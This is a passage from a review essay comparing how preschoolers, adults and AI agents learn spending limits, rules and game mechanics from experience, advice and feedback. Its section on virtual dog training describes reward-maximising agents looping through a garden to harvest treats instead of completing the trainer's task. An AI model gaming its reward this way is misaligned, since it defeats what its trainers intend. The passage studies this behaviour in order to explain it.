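The extra sentence contained hardly any new information. All the children had seen both games and knew how many marbles they had and where they were going next, so they could have worked out that a marble they didn't use now would still be there later. Stating that conclusion for them more than doubled the average.

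*The effects of cognitive and environmental factors on children's early saving* (Dueck, Castro and colleagues, 2024) found a similar effect with tokens instead of marbles. The 187 children, aged three to seven, could spend their tokens immediately on a less attractive reward or keep them for a better one three minutes later. Half the children heard a reminder that they could save, and these children were significantly more likely to keep at least one token.

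Making a budget for somebody else can also help children save. In *Preschoolers' Saving Performance*, Jerome gave 75 children aged three to five tokens that they could spend on prizes. Some first made a budget for themselves, some made one for another person, and some made no budget. More children saved at least one token in the two budgeting groups than in the group without a budget, and whose budget they made had no clear effect. Children who had set aside at least one token in their plan were more likely to save when they played.

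Zhang and colleagues had 115 four-year-olds each imagine a scene and act it out on a felt board before playing with three real marbles. In the first group, the child put two felt marbles on a picture of the small game and one on a picture of the big game, and the experimenter suggested that saving one would feel good. In the second group, the child put all three on the small game, and the experimenter suggested that having none left would feel sad. The other two groups acted out bedtime, with either a favourite story or a parent refusing to read another.

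| What the child imagined | Saved at least one marble | Average number saved |
|---|---|---|
| Saving a marble and feeling happy | 56.7% | 0.97 |
| Saving no marbles and feeling sad | 28.6% | 0.32 |
| Hearing a favourite bedtime story | 14.3% | 0.14 |
| Wanting another story and not getting it | 24.1% | 0.33 |

The children who imagined a favourite story expected to feel just as happy as the first group but saved the least, so a good mood doesn't explain the first group's result. All four groups imagined the future, so that alone doesn't explain it either. Zhang and colleagues also review earlier experiments in which children thought about unrelated future events before choosing between a small reward now and a larger one later. Thinking about these events had no effect in two of the experiments and made children's choices worse in another.

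The first group may have done better partly because it had an example to copy. Its felt board showed how to divide three marbles, while the second group's board showed how to use them all up. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which preschoolers were more likely to copy a child in a story than to follow an adult's explicit instructions. Copying can't explain the whole result, because four children in the first group saved all three marbles instead of dividing them.

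Children in the second group, who imagined an empty bag, were not significantly more likely to save than children who imagined bedtime, whereas many children in Metcalf and Atance's experiment saved after they had actually run out. The two experiments used different children and different instructions, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that describing a failure to a four-year-old may not have the same effect as experiencing it, and that showing the child what to do instead may work better.

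### When advice makes no difference

The experimenter in Zhang and colleagues' study reminded every child that they could save some marbles for the big game, but most of the children who then acted out bedtime still saved nothing. By contrast, a similar reminder had a large effect in the 2017 experiment. That reminder came just before the child entered the first room. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the felt-board activity came in between, so the children may have forgotten the reminder or stopped thinking about it. They also had three marbles to divide instead of five. A reminder seems to be an unreliable way to help children save at this age.

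A larger experiment tested four strategies for helping young children save. Brock University's *Brock researchers explore strategies to help young children save money* (2024) describes the study, which was published as *The impact of strategies on young children's saving for the future* (2024). A team led by Ege Kamber gave four tokens each to 254 children aged three to five, who played a computer game set in a town with several places to visit. The children could spend their tokens on small stickers along the way or keep three for a larger sticker at the end. One group played without further guidance. The other four groups each used one strategy: deciding in advance how to divide the tokens, keeping track of them during the game, imagining what an adult would do, or imagining what another child would do. Older children saved more, but none of the strategies produced significantly more saving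 than playing without guidance.

Caitlin Mahy, who supervised the study, suggests that tokens are too abstract for preschoolers because they only represent money, while a marble is itself the thing a child wants to use. But Jerome's budgeting groups and the reminder group of Dueck and colleagues also used tokens, and they saved more than their comparison groups. The standard for success may matter more, since a child in Kamber's game had to keep three of four tokens to get the larger sticker, whereas the other two studies counted a child as a saver for keeping just one. All the children in Kamber's game had also heard at the start that they could save, so the experiment didn't test what happens when nobody mentions saving.

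Together, the experiments suggest that a few words or a simple plan can often get a preschooler to save something on the first try, but don't reliably get the child to save enough to reach a goal.

### Saving for a toy with a robber on the board

Older children can manage longer games with more ways to lose. In a play economy that Sonuga-Barke and Webley described in 1993, children aged 4, 6, 9 and 12 moved around a board and tried to keep enough tokens to buy a toy at the end. They passed a robber, who could take their tokens, and a sweet shop, where they might be tempted to spend them. They could protect their tokens from both by putting them in a bank beforehand, but they had to take some out in time to pay a toll and buy the toy.

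Children used the bank more as they got older, with the largest difference between ages six and nine. Using it before the sweet shop takes some self-knowledge, because the child has to predict that she will want sweets and act beforehand to stop herself from buying them. Most of the methods for artificial agents discussed earlier train the agent's choices directly and don't give it a way to lock up its own money.

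The children played on three visits but didn't improve with practice, in contrast to the quick improvement in the marble game. A possible reason is that a child who sits in a room with an empty bag can easily tell what went wrong, while a child who can't afford the toy at the end of a long board might blame the robber, the sweets, the toll or a forgotten visit to the bank, and so learns less from the failure alone. Reinforcement learning agents have the same difficulty with delayed consequences.

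Otto and colleagues used a similar game in 2006 with children between about 6 and 12. Later writers disagree about whether older children did better. Dueck reports that 12-year-olds saved more tokens than 6-year-olds, while others report no significant difference in how many children saved enough for the toy. They agree that strategies changed with age, but describe the younger children's strategies differently. According to Zhang and colleagues, six-year-olds tended to spend at first and then stop, whereas older children saved first and spent towards the end, once they had more than enough for the toy. Smith, Echelbarger and colleagues say in *Spendthrifts and Tightwads in Childhood* (2017) that younger children's simpler strategies included not spending at all.

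Spending nothing is a safe way to reach the goal, and it requires no arithmetic. But the child misses out on whatever the spare tokens could have bought. Artificial agents did something similar when they faced a penalty for overspending and could not see their balance. To spend only the spare tokens, a child has to compare the tokens in hand with the price of the toy and allow for future losses. Many children seem to start doing this somewhere between the ages of six and nine.

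Advice can still help at this age. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which children aged 8 to 11 watched videos before deciding what to do with money. Those encouraged to think about reaching their goals saved more than those encouraged to enjoy the present and those who watched something unrelated.

Children's feelings about spending also matter. Smith and colleagues had two toy animals make opposite statements about spending or saving money, and asked 225 children aged 5 to 10 which animal was more like them. The children could later save or spend real money. Their answers predicted what they did, even after the researchers allowed for age and for how much each child liked the things on offer. Two children who understand a budget equally well may therefore treat it differently because spending feels worse to one of them.

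### What parents say about money

The marble experiments measure the effect of one sentence over a few minutes. Parents talk to their children for years, and surveys suggest that this talk goes along with more saving later. Dueck reviews several of them:

- Agnew (2018) compared conversations about money, bank accounts and allowances among 14- and 15-year-olds. Conversations with parents had the strongest link with saving.
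- Webley and Nyhus (2013) asked people aged 18 to 32 what their parents had done when they were 8 to 12. Those whose parents had discussed money and encouraged saving had significantly more savings.
- Bucciol and Veronesi (2014) asked people aged 18 to 80 about their lives between 8 and 16. Those whose parents had taught them to save now saved more.

None of these surveys can show that parents' talk about money caused their children to save. Parents who discuss money may also have more of it, and a child from a wealthier home has more to save. In an earlier study of Dutch families, Webley and Nyhus found that teenagers from higher-income households had more savings as adults. Parents also pass on genes and habits, so a careful parent might raise a careful child without mentioning a budget. A teenager's existing interest in saving can also prompt the conversations.

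Memory is another problem, because a 70-year-old who has saved all her life may be more likely to remember a parent's advice than one who has not, even if both heard the same advice. To settle whether parents' advice leads children to save, researchers would have to randomly choose which parents talk to their children about money, then follow the children for years.

Dueck and colleagues looked for the same link in younger children. Parents who reported more saving practices with their child also reported that the child saved more at home. But the same parents answered both questions, and a parent who wants to seem responsible could exaggerate both answers.

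Practice with money may matter as well as talking about it. Smith and colleagues describe a 1991 experiment in which children bought toys with either cash or a pretend credit card that they could exchange for cash. Children without an allowance spent more when they had the card, while those with one spent the same amount either way. The allowance may have taught them that money on a card is still money, though here too the families that gave an allowance could have differed in other ways.

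### Mental abilities that mostly did not predict saving

Psychologists had good reasons to expect three abilities to be linked to saving. Inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse, should help a child leave the small game alone. Working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it, should help her think about the second room while she is still in the first. Theory of mind should help because picturing what one will want later is somewhat like picturing what another person wants now.

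Most results with preschoolers have been negative. Atance and colleagues measured all three abilities in 2017 and, according to Dueck, found no significant link between any of them and saving. Kamawar and colleagues found no link between saving and self-control. In Jerome's experiment, scores on a set of theory-of-mind tasks did not significantly predict saving. Metcalf and Atance used two such tasks in 2011. One showed a weak link with saving in the second round, but the link was significant only when they excluded 14 children who had not used all the marbles they saved.

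Zhang and colleagues tested theory of mind by showing each child a crayon box that turned out to hold sticking plasters, then asking what a puppet who had never looked inside would think was in it. A child who says "crayons" understands that the puppet can be wrong. The theory-of-mind score also included a question about the child's own earlier belief. Its correlation with the number of marbles saved was 0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with marbles saved was −0.02 for executive function (a set of skills that includes controlling impulses) and 0.08 for working memory.

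This study of about 110 children can't rule out a weak correlation of 0.1 or 0.2, but it would very probably have detected a strong one. The task also makes correlations harder to detect, because about 69 percent of the children saved nothing and the marble count doesn't distinguish those who nearly saved from those who never considered it.

Some studies, mostly using questionnaires, do link self-control to saving. Dueck and colleagues found that parents who rated their child's inhibitory control higher also reported more saving at home, although parents again supplied both ratings. They also mention a study in which 9- to 11-year-olds who described themselves as more self-controlled saved more. Self-control may start to matter for saving only when children are older, or questionnaires may capture everyday behaviour that a short laboratory test misses. Tsui and Atance (2022) write in *Young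 Children's Saving and Their Episodic Future Thinking* that little is known about what drives the development of saving, and these mixed results support this.

The negative results on theory of mind count against the idea that understanding other minds makes a preschooler better at providing for her own future. But the number of marbles she saves doesn't measure how well she interprets a request such as "make it last", because nobody in the marble game asks her to save.

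### Adults with budgets

Adults understand budgets far better than preschoolers do, but many still don't manage money as they would like. Smith and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of working Americans save too little to keep up their standard of living in retirement. They also describe research on adults who are unhappy with their own spending. "Spendthrifts" feel too little pain at parting with money and spend more than they would like, while "tightwads" feel so much that they spend less than they would like. The two groups differ very little in income.

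The way people pay can change how much they spend, even when the amount they can afford stays the same. Tightwads tend to spend more with a credit card than with cash, probably because paying by card is less painful. Spendthrifts tend to spend less if something reminds them what else they could buy with the money. Like the sentence in the marble game, this reminder states something they could have worked out alone.

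Many adults also divide their money into mental budgets. Heath and Soll found in *Mental Budgeting and Consumer Decisions* (1996) that people set aside amounts for categories such as entertainment and count their purchases against them. This makes a large limit easier to keep, because a person has to watch only one small total at a time. But people set these amounts before they know what they will want or need that month, so they often allow too much for one category and too little for another. Someone who has used up her entertainment money may turn down a concert she would love, then buy a shirt she hardly wants because she still has money left for clothes.

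## Learning limits from other people: advice, correction and inferred intentions

A mushroom picker can learn which mushrooms are poisonous from a more experienced picker, without eating one. *Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) starts from this example and presents a mathematical model of how people combine advice with their own experience. The model helps explain how people can learn to avoid a danger without encountering it, and how bad advice can keep them away from something harmless.

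### How a warning can replace a death

The model uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

T is a theory of how the world works, such as "yellow squares kill the player". E is the learner's own experience, and L is what someone has said. P(T) is the probability the learner gives the theory before seeing any evidence. P(E | T) is the probability of the experience if the theory is true, and P(L | T) is the probability that a speaker who believed the theory would say those words. The learner multiplies these three numbers for each theory, then scales the results so they add up to one.

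Suppose somebody starting a new video game thinks there is a 10 percent chance that yellow squares kill. They haven't touched anything yet, so they have no evidence of their own either way. An earlier player has left a note that says "avoid yellow". If yellow squares kill, there is a 60 percent chance that a player would leave such a note. If they don't, there is a 2 percent chance that a player would leave one by mistake.

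- Yellow kills: 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.060
- Yellow is harmless: 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.018

Dividing 0.060 by the total of 0.078 gives 0.77. The note has raised the probability from 10 to 77 percent, and nobody has died.

That is enough to change what a sensible player does. Suppose touching a yellow square earns one point if the square is safe and loses five if it kills. Before reading the note, the player would gain 0.4 points on average by touching one, so it makes sense to try. After reading it, the player would lose about 3.6 points on average.

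The learner needs theory of mind to estimate P(L | T), because it depends on what this speaker knows and would bother to say. If the writer warns people about everything, and would have left the note half the time even if yellow were harmless, the probability that yellow is harmful rises only from 10 to 12 percent. A second warning from an independent writer would raise it from 77 to 99 percent, but a note copied from the first one would add nothing. If the reliable writer leaves a note that doesn't mention yellow, the probability falls from 10 to about 4 percent.

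An agent trained from scratch can't read the note, so P(L | T) is the same for both theories and the probability stays at 10 percent.

The same reasoning works for money. When a parent hands over ten dollars and says "make it last until Sunday", a child can infer that no more money is coming before then, because the parent would have had little reason to say this if more were coming on Wednesday.

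### Ten video games, with and without advice

Colas and colleagues tested their model on ten simple games made of coloured squares, each with four levels. Players had to discover what each colour did and how to win. The researchers recruited 122 adults online and analysed the results of 120, in three groups of 40. One group learned from experience alone, another read a message from an earlier human player, and the third read a message from the computer model. Each person played five of the games, and those given a message could reread it while playing. The human writers earned a bonus that depended on how well their reader did.

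The number of lives is unclear. Colas and colleagues give it as 15 in the procedure and the instructions to participants, but as ten in the design overview and the results. The results may cover only the first ten of 15 lives. The comparison between groups doesn't depend on the number, as long as it was the same for every group.

Human advice reduced the median number of attempts people needed from 4 to 2.25. In four of the games, players (both people and the computer model) who had read a warning about a danger died 37 to 67 percent less often. In a game that requires players to make tools by combining objects, those who had read about this found the essential combinations 43 to 83 percent faster. The warnings may not account for all of the reduction in deaths, since a writer who mentions dangers probably writes a better message in general.

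Human advice also helped the computer model, reducing its median number of attempts from 2.5 to 1.25. The model holds 20 theories at a time, each a small program it can run to predict what would happen in the game. To weigh a message, it uses a language model, Llama 3.1, to estimate how likely someone who believed each theory would be to use those exact words.

A game with just five kinds of object allows more than 10²⁰ possible theories, so the right one is unlikely to be among the first 20. The model therefore uses the message to suggest new theories as well as to weigh existing ones. When the researchers removed the suggestion step, the model's learning score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines levels completed with lives used, dropped by 0.058, to only 0.030 above the score for learning from experience alone. Much of the value of advice seems to come from raising possibilities the learner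 would not have considered. This fits the finding that many preschoolers save more after an adult mentions that they can.

Colas and colleagues also tested two other agents. A standard deep reinforcement learning agent, which learns with a large neural network, solved no level of any game in ten lives. An agent that used Llama 3.1 to choose its moves never solved more than one level per game and usually solved none, and advice did not significantly help it. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so this result may not hold for newer models.

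Advice cannot explain the whole gap between people and the reinforcement learning agent. The agent received no advice, but neither did the experience-only group, whose median participant still solved nine of the ten games. Most of the gap must come from what people knew before they started, including the instructions, which listed possible ways of winning and losing. The computer model had a similar head start, because its designers gave it the full list of object types and interactions that the games could contain. The researchers left out agents trained to follow language, on the grounds that these need thousands of episodes paired with text and each player here received a single new message.

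One game includes something like a budget. White squares protect the player against green ones, but each green square the player destroys uses up one white square, and touching a green square with no white squares left is fatal. A message generated by the computer model included a warning that each kill would use up a resource. A human player advised eating the white tiles to knock down the green ones, but didn't mention that the white tiles run out. These are only two examples, but they show that an experienced person can easily pass on a rule and forget to mention the limit.

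Advice helped least in games that depend on fast reactions. A player who knows that red squares are dangerous still has to dodge them. Similarly, thirsty students who understood the rules of their budget still drank too much too early.

These games also enforced their own rules, whereas people can break most spending limits without being punished. People depend more on how others react to learn limits like these.

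### Praise and scolding as messages

Suppose a girl spends her whole allowance on sweets on Monday, and her father scolds her. She could treat the scolding as a penalty to weigh against the pleasure of the sweets, as a reinforcement learning agent would. Alternatively, she could treat it as a message about what her father wants, in which case even a mild remark could be enough to teach her the limit.

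Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested what kind of learner people have in mind when they teach, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019). Participants trained virtual dogs on a three-by-three grid of tiles. The dog started at the bottom left and had to reach a house at the top right by going up twice and then right twice, which kept it out of a garden covering the four tiles at the bottom right. After each step, the participant could give the dog a mild electric shock, scold it, do nothing, praise it or give it a few treats.

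If the dog interprets feedback as a message, the best way to teach it is to reward every correct step and punish every wrong one. A dog that only wants treats can exploit this. Suppose each correct step earns one point and each wrong step loses one. Taking the correct route to the house earns four points and ends the day. But the dog can also go up twice and right once, down through the garden, and left out of it to where it began. It earns three points on the path, loses two in the garden and gains one for leaving it, for a total of two. With ten steps in a day, one loop followed by the correct route earns six points instead of four.

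In the first experiment, each participant responded to 24 different dogs, each taking a single step. Together, the steps covered every possible move. The responses of 36 of the 39 participants contained at least one loop that would have benefited the dog. To avoid assuming that one praise cancels one scolding, the researchers also asked participants which combinations of punishments and rewards a dog would prefer to nothing, and used their answers to count the longer loops.

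Many participants gave more rewards than the simple scheme requires. Of the 39, 15 mostly rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones, but another 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, including steps in the wrong direction. A dog trained this way could keep earning treats by walking back and forth.

In a later experiment, 180 participants trained dogs that learned from their feedback over ten game days. Dogs whose algorithm treated feedback as evidence about which behaviour the trainer wanted learned the whole task. Dogs whose algorithms maximised reward learned to stay on the path, but they tended to keep collecting treats there instead of going into the house. Participants did not reduce the treats for the early steps when this happened. Algorithms that were better at maximising reward generally did worse at what the trainer wanted.

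With every algorithm, the dog learned the task when simulated trainers rewarded it only for entering the house and punished it for entering the garden or turning back. The problem was a mismatch between how people teach and how the agent learns. The results were similar when the learner was a virtual four-year-old who had to get to the bathroom without tracking mud onto a white carpet.

Some evidence suggests that people adjust over time. By the time a dog had performed perfectly for seven days, participants had cut their rewards enough that the loop through the garden no longer reliably earned the dog a net reward, though they still rewarded the individual steps. The experiments measured only how people teach virtual learners, not how real children respond, and a real child probably cares about both the message and the treat.

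The loop is easy to recreate with money. If a parent praises a child every time she puts a dollar in her savings jar, a child who only wanted praise could keep taking the same dollar out and putting it back. Most children would understand that the parent wants them to save, but an agent trained on the same praise would have no reason not to repeat the trick.

People also seem to expect punishment to work as a message. In experiments described in *Punishment*, people expected a punishment that conveyed disapproval without imposing any loss on the offender to be as effective as one that imposed a loss, and in some situations they preferred the punishment without a loss. Ho and colleagues cite related research in which people who punished somebody for wronging them were satisfied only if the offender showed that they understood why they were punished.

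However, a message without words can be ambiguous. The girl whose father scolds her might conclude that she shouldn't eat sweets, shouldn't go to that shop, or shouldn't spend all her money at once. To choose correctly, she needs to know what he cares about. A reinforcement learning agent faces the same ambiguity with much less information to resolve it, so it may need many more penalties to learn which feature of its behaviour triggers them.

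Designers can build agents that interpret feedback more the way people intend it. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) introduced two algorithms that treat feedback as communication and account for the trainer's teaching strategy, since trainers mean different things when they give no feedback.

### Rules that children infer

Children start enforcing rules on others soon after learning them. In *The Sources of Normativity*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) taught two- and three-year-olds simple games with invented names. In one, called "daxing", the player pushes a block across a board with a wooden bat until it falls into a gutter. An adult demonstrated this, and also tilted the board so the block slid into the gutter, which she treated as a mistake. A puppet called Max then said he was going to dax, but tilted the board instead.

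Many three-year-olds objected, sometimes saying things like "It does not go like this!" They rarely objected in a control version, where Max did the same thing but the adult had presented both actions as equally acceptable. Two-year-olds also objected more when Max made a mistake than in the control version, but they mostly told him what to do and seldom referred to a rule.

A follow-up experiment tested whether children understood when the rule applied. The children first learned a game with building blocks. Three-year-olds protested if Max said he wanted to play the game and then used the blocks to build, but they mostly left him alone if he had said he would rather build. This suggests that three-year-olds can understand that a rule binds only the people taking part in an activity. They would need the same understanding to see that a spending limit for a school trip does not apply at home.

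Children may learn some rules even earlier. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2019) taught toddlers a simple game-like action. As their title, *Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Correct Non-Conforming Actions by Others*, indicates, some of the toddlers corrected people who did something else.

In all these cases an adult had taught the child a game. Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, included a condition without teaching. In one task, a woman the child did not know sat at a separate table, rummaged in a bag of rubbish, and took out a piece of bark and a hooked branch. She used the branch to pull the bark towards her, as if the idea had just occurred to her. A puppet then moved the bark in a slightly different way, with the same result. With other children, the woman either addressed them directly, as a teacher would, or moved the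 bark by accident.

The researchers found that three-year-olds inferred a rule even when the adult had done nothing to suggest one, and protested when the puppet broke it. They call the children "promiscuous normativists", meaning that the children see rules where there are none. An earlier experiment by Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) had suggested that children were more cautious, inferring a rule if the adult performed the action as though it were familiar, but not if the adult seemed to be making it up.

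An agent trained only on a task reward makes the opposite mistake of ignoring any limit that the reward leaves out. A child who follows an unnecessary rule misses out on something, but this is usually less harmful than ignoring a real limit, which may do damage that nobody can undo.

Some researchers doubt that these experiments reveal much about social rules. In *Young children's protest*, Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015) examine what researchers can and cannot infer about a child's understanding from her protest. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that the rules that define a game are not social norms. A player who tilts the board is doing something other than daxing, rather than daxing badly. A budget, by contrast, restricts an activity that exists without it, since people who overspend are still shopping. The paper also cites studies of children's ordinary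 play, in which norms are flexible and children negotiate them as they go.

The experiments also used only rules about how to perform a single action, not limits on a running total. They make it plausible that a three-year-old could learn "don't touch Daddy's wallet" from one incident. It is less clear that she could learn "don't spend more than three tokens" as quickly, because many preschoolers in the marble experiments used up everything they had.

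### Knowledge that outlives the learner

Several researchers argue that learning from others is the main reason people manage so much better than other animals. The psychologist Michael Tomasello emphasises children's ability to understand and share other people's intentions. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people survive by using accumulated know-how that no one could work out alone. Schmidt and colleagues mention the "ratchet effect", in which each generation keeps the improvements the last one made and adds its own.

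The psychologist Cecilia Heyes agrees that culture is central, but she thinks children learn imitation and theory of mind largely from the people around them, much as they learn to read. If she is right, some of what looks like inborn common sense comes from years of teaching. Comparing a child with an untrained agent would then be less fair, because even a three-year-old would have had thousands of hours of instruction in how to learn from others.

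Colas and colleagues simulated how agents pass on knowledge, using chains of ten agents. Each agent had only two lives in a game before it wrote a message for the next agent. Performance improved over the generations in every game except two that the first agent had already mastered, and in some games it was nearly perfect by the second generation. The design follows a 2021 study by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, who found similar gradual improvement in people playing the same type of game.

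The improvement does not prove that passing messages is more efficient than practising alone, because a chain of ten agents has 20 lives between them, and the same model could solve all ten games alone within ten lives. The advantage of a chain is that others can still use what an agent learned after it dies. A single learner can't learn from a fatal mistake, but anybody who saw it happen can warn others. For example, if someone dies from eating a poisonous mushroom, the warning can protect a whole village for generations.

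The games provide only limited support for the view that culture explains human performance. People who received no advice did far better than the reinforcement learning agent, which suggests that they didn't need a teacher for this task. But they were adults who had spent their lives learning from others, and no experiment can remove the effects of that learning.

### What teaching costs

People sometimes pass on mistakes along with knowledge. In the experiment by Colas and colleagues, 11 percent of human messages contained errors. One warned about green blocks that were harmless. Both the person and the computer model that received this message avoided green blocks completely for the first three episodes, while other players touched them about five times on average.

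False warnings last because people obey them. In the yellow squares example, a player who touched one and survived would know at once that the note was wrong. But at 77 percent, touching one is a bad bet, so the player never finds out. If that player later writes a note for somebody else, it may well include the warning.

Even correct teaching can discourage people from looking further. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) introduced preschoolers to a new toy in different ways. *Can there be "too much" instruction?* (Glessmer, 2015) describes 85 children in four groups. The experimenter told one group she would show them how her toy worked, demonstrated a single function, and said, "This is how my toy works!" Other children saw her break off the demonstration, or saw an adult who didn't seem to know the toy. *Direct instruction can thwart independent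 exploration* (PsyPost, 2011) reports that explicit instruction made children less likely to explore and discover things for themselves.

The children's behavior seems reasonable under Bayes' rule. Suppose a child thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the toy has a second function, and that a teacher who knew of one would show it 90 percent of the time. If the teacher shows only one function, the probability of a second falls to about 9 percent. But if a phone call interrupts the lesson, not being shown a second function is only weak evidence that there isn't one, so the child has good reason to keep looking.

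The simulated chains of players ran into the same difficulty. One game could be won either by shooting the attackers or by recapturing the bases they had damaged, but messages could describe only one of these strategies. Later agents sometimes did worse than earlier ones. Colas and colleagues suggest that the advice had discouraged them from trying the other strategy.

They propose that learners could choose their teachers more carefully or combine advice from several. This would help especially with false warnings, because a learner could check a warning without testing it. Suppose the player who has read "avoid yellow" finds a second, independent note that says yellow is safe. If players write such a note with probability 0.3 when yellow is safe and 0.02 when it kills, the probability that yellow kills drops from 77 to 18 percent.

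## People and agents learning the same unfamiliar games

When people and agents play the same new game, researchers can change what a player recognises on the screen without changing how the game works, and see how much this slows each learner.

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, started with a small platform game in which a robot has to reach a princess by climbing ladders and stepping on bricks, while avoiding fire and an angry pink creature. Forty people played it without instructions and without being told which figure they controlled. They finished in just under a minute on average, with about 3,000 inputs. Another forty played the same game with meaningless textures in place of the pictures, and took about two minutes and 6,500 inputs.

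A reinforcement learning agent took about 4 million inputs to solve either version. The game gave a reward only at the end, and standard agents were too slow to finish it. Dubey and colleagues therefore used a curiosity-driven agent, which earns extra reward for reaching situations it can't yet predict. Changing the pictures made little difference to this agent, because it started with no knowledge of what a ladder was.

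### Removing the clues from a game

Dubey and colleagues then built a larger game in which the player has to fetch a key and take it to a door. Touching a monster, jumping on spikes or falling off the lowest platform sends the player back to the start. They made several versions that looked different but had the same layout and shortest route, and recruited a different group of 120 people for each.

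| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Different game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need alternating left and right presses | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Plain coloured blocks replace the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Patterns like those on platforms and ladders fill the empty space | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Misleading pictures (coins for monsters, fire for ladders) | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
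| Patterns fill the empty space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Coloured decoys hide the real objects | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All these visual clues removed | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

The pictures helped people partly by showing them what to do first. Nearly everyone who played the original game went to the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 did so when both were drawn as plain blocks.

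Hiding which things were objects hurt players' performance more than hiding what the objects meant. A player who sees a few coloured blocks on a plain background knows where to look, but when decoys cover every platform, the player has no reason to try one spot before another. Similarity also matters a great deal, because it lets a player learn about many objects at once. In the plain-block version, a player who dies on one spike can recognise the others by their colour.

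Knowledge of physics and controls seems to help too. When Dubey and colleagues either turned the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, or reversed the arrow keys, people took about three minutes.

The version without any of the visual clues was so unpleasant that many people gave up, and the researchers had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25. Many participants said they could solve it only by memorising it. If the people who quit were slower than those who stayed, the 20-minute average understates how hard the game was.

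Even so, people didn't become as slow as the agent. They took 20 minutes, which is roughly 60,000 inputs at about 3,000 a minute, while the agent needed 4 million for the smaller game. These players still knew that things fall, that arrow keys move a figure and that games have goals. They may also be better than the agent at learning from what happens to them. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it shows that prior knowledge makes people more than ten times faster in this game.

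The larger game was too hard for the agent, so Dubey and colleagues tested it on altered versions of the small one. Removing the objects' meaning, their distinctness or the clues about where to walk and climb had no significant effect. Removing visual similarity nearly doubled the average number of inputs the agent needed. Its neural network processes every part of the image in the same way, which amounts to assuming that things that look alike behave alike. Even this from-scratch agent therefore had a little prior knowledge, which its designers supplied when they chose the network. The averages cover only successful runs, so they don't show how often the agent failed.

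Dubey and colleagues also compared their results with the order in which babies develop. Babies treat objects as separate, connected things by two months, group things by similarity at three to five months, and learn to recognise particular objects and tell a step from a cliff at around 18 months. The earliest abilities were also the most important in the game. This is suggestive, but four items would match in order by chance one time in 24, and the last two mattered about equally.

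Prior knowledge can also make people do worse. In another game, a robot and a princess stood in a room with rewards hidden in the empty space. All 30 human players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent moving at random found the hidden rewards and scored almost four times as much. Like the preschoolers who stopped exploring a toy after a teacher showed them how it worked, the players had a reasonable belief that kept them from exploring further.

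### An agent that starts with theories

If prior knowledge mostly explains how fast people learn, an agent with similar knowledge should learn about as fast. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) introduces such an agent, EMPA (Exploring, Modeling and Planning Agent), and compares it with 300 people on 90 simple video games.

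EMPA receives a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, so it doesn't have to learn to identify them from the image. It also assumes that every game consists of kinds of objects, rules for what happens when two kinds touch, and conditions for winning and losing. A theory of the game is a short program that fills in these details, which might specify that boxes move when pushed and disappear into holes. A game with ten kinds of object has more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible theories.

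EMPA chooses among theories using Bayes' rule, so a theory becomes more probable when it predicts what happened. To collect evidence, EMPA brings together kinds of objects it has never seen touch. It may plan a long route just to find out what a key does, a sequence of actions that random exploration would rarely produce.

EMPA then uses its most probable theory to simulate the game and searches for a sequence of actions that wins. The search would take too long if only winning counted, so EMPA also gives credit for steps along the way. If the exit needs a key, for example, EMPA gives some credit for reaching the key and for moving closer to it.

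In a game called Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key that unlocks the exit. EMPA and the median person both solved all five levels in fewer than 1,000 steps. A standard deep reinforcement learning agent, DDQN, won the first level as quickly as people did, but it needed 250,000 steps to get through the first two levels and did not solve the other three within a million steps.

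Tsividis and colleagues measured learning efficiency with this formula:

efficiency = (levels completed ÷ levels in the game) × (levels completed ÷ steps taken)

A player who completes all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 1 × 5/1,000 = 0.005. One who completes only two in 250,000 steps scores 0.4 × 2/250,000 = 0.0000032, about 1,600 times lower.

EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games, and it was more efficient than people on about two-thirds. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. When the researchers replaced EMPA's deliberate exploration with mostly random exploration, it failed badly in games that require several steps in the right order. Knowing what kinds of rules to expect was therefore not enough unless the agent also used that knowledge to decide what to try.

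The comparison with DDQN is less informative than it appears, because people usually finished these games within 1,000 actions, when DDQN is still acting at random by design. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge this and say they didn't intend DDQN as a serious account of human learning.

The match between EMPA and people also has limits. EMPA writes its theories in part of the same language the designers used to write the games, so the theories it considers are bound to include one very close to the game's actual rules. A person facing an unfamiliar game has no such guarantee. The results show that this kind of knowledge, combined with good exploration and planning, is enough to learn the games as fast as people do. They don't show whether people store their knowledge in this form or where that knowledge comes from. Tsividis and colleagues attribute it to evolution, development and culture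 together.

An agent like EMPA can also learn only rules that its language can express. If the language had no way to describe a running total, the agent could never learn a budget, no matter how often it ran out of money.

### How much experience should count

A person who learns a game in a minute has already been learning about the world since childhood, and researchers disagree about whether to count that earlier learning when comparing people with agents.

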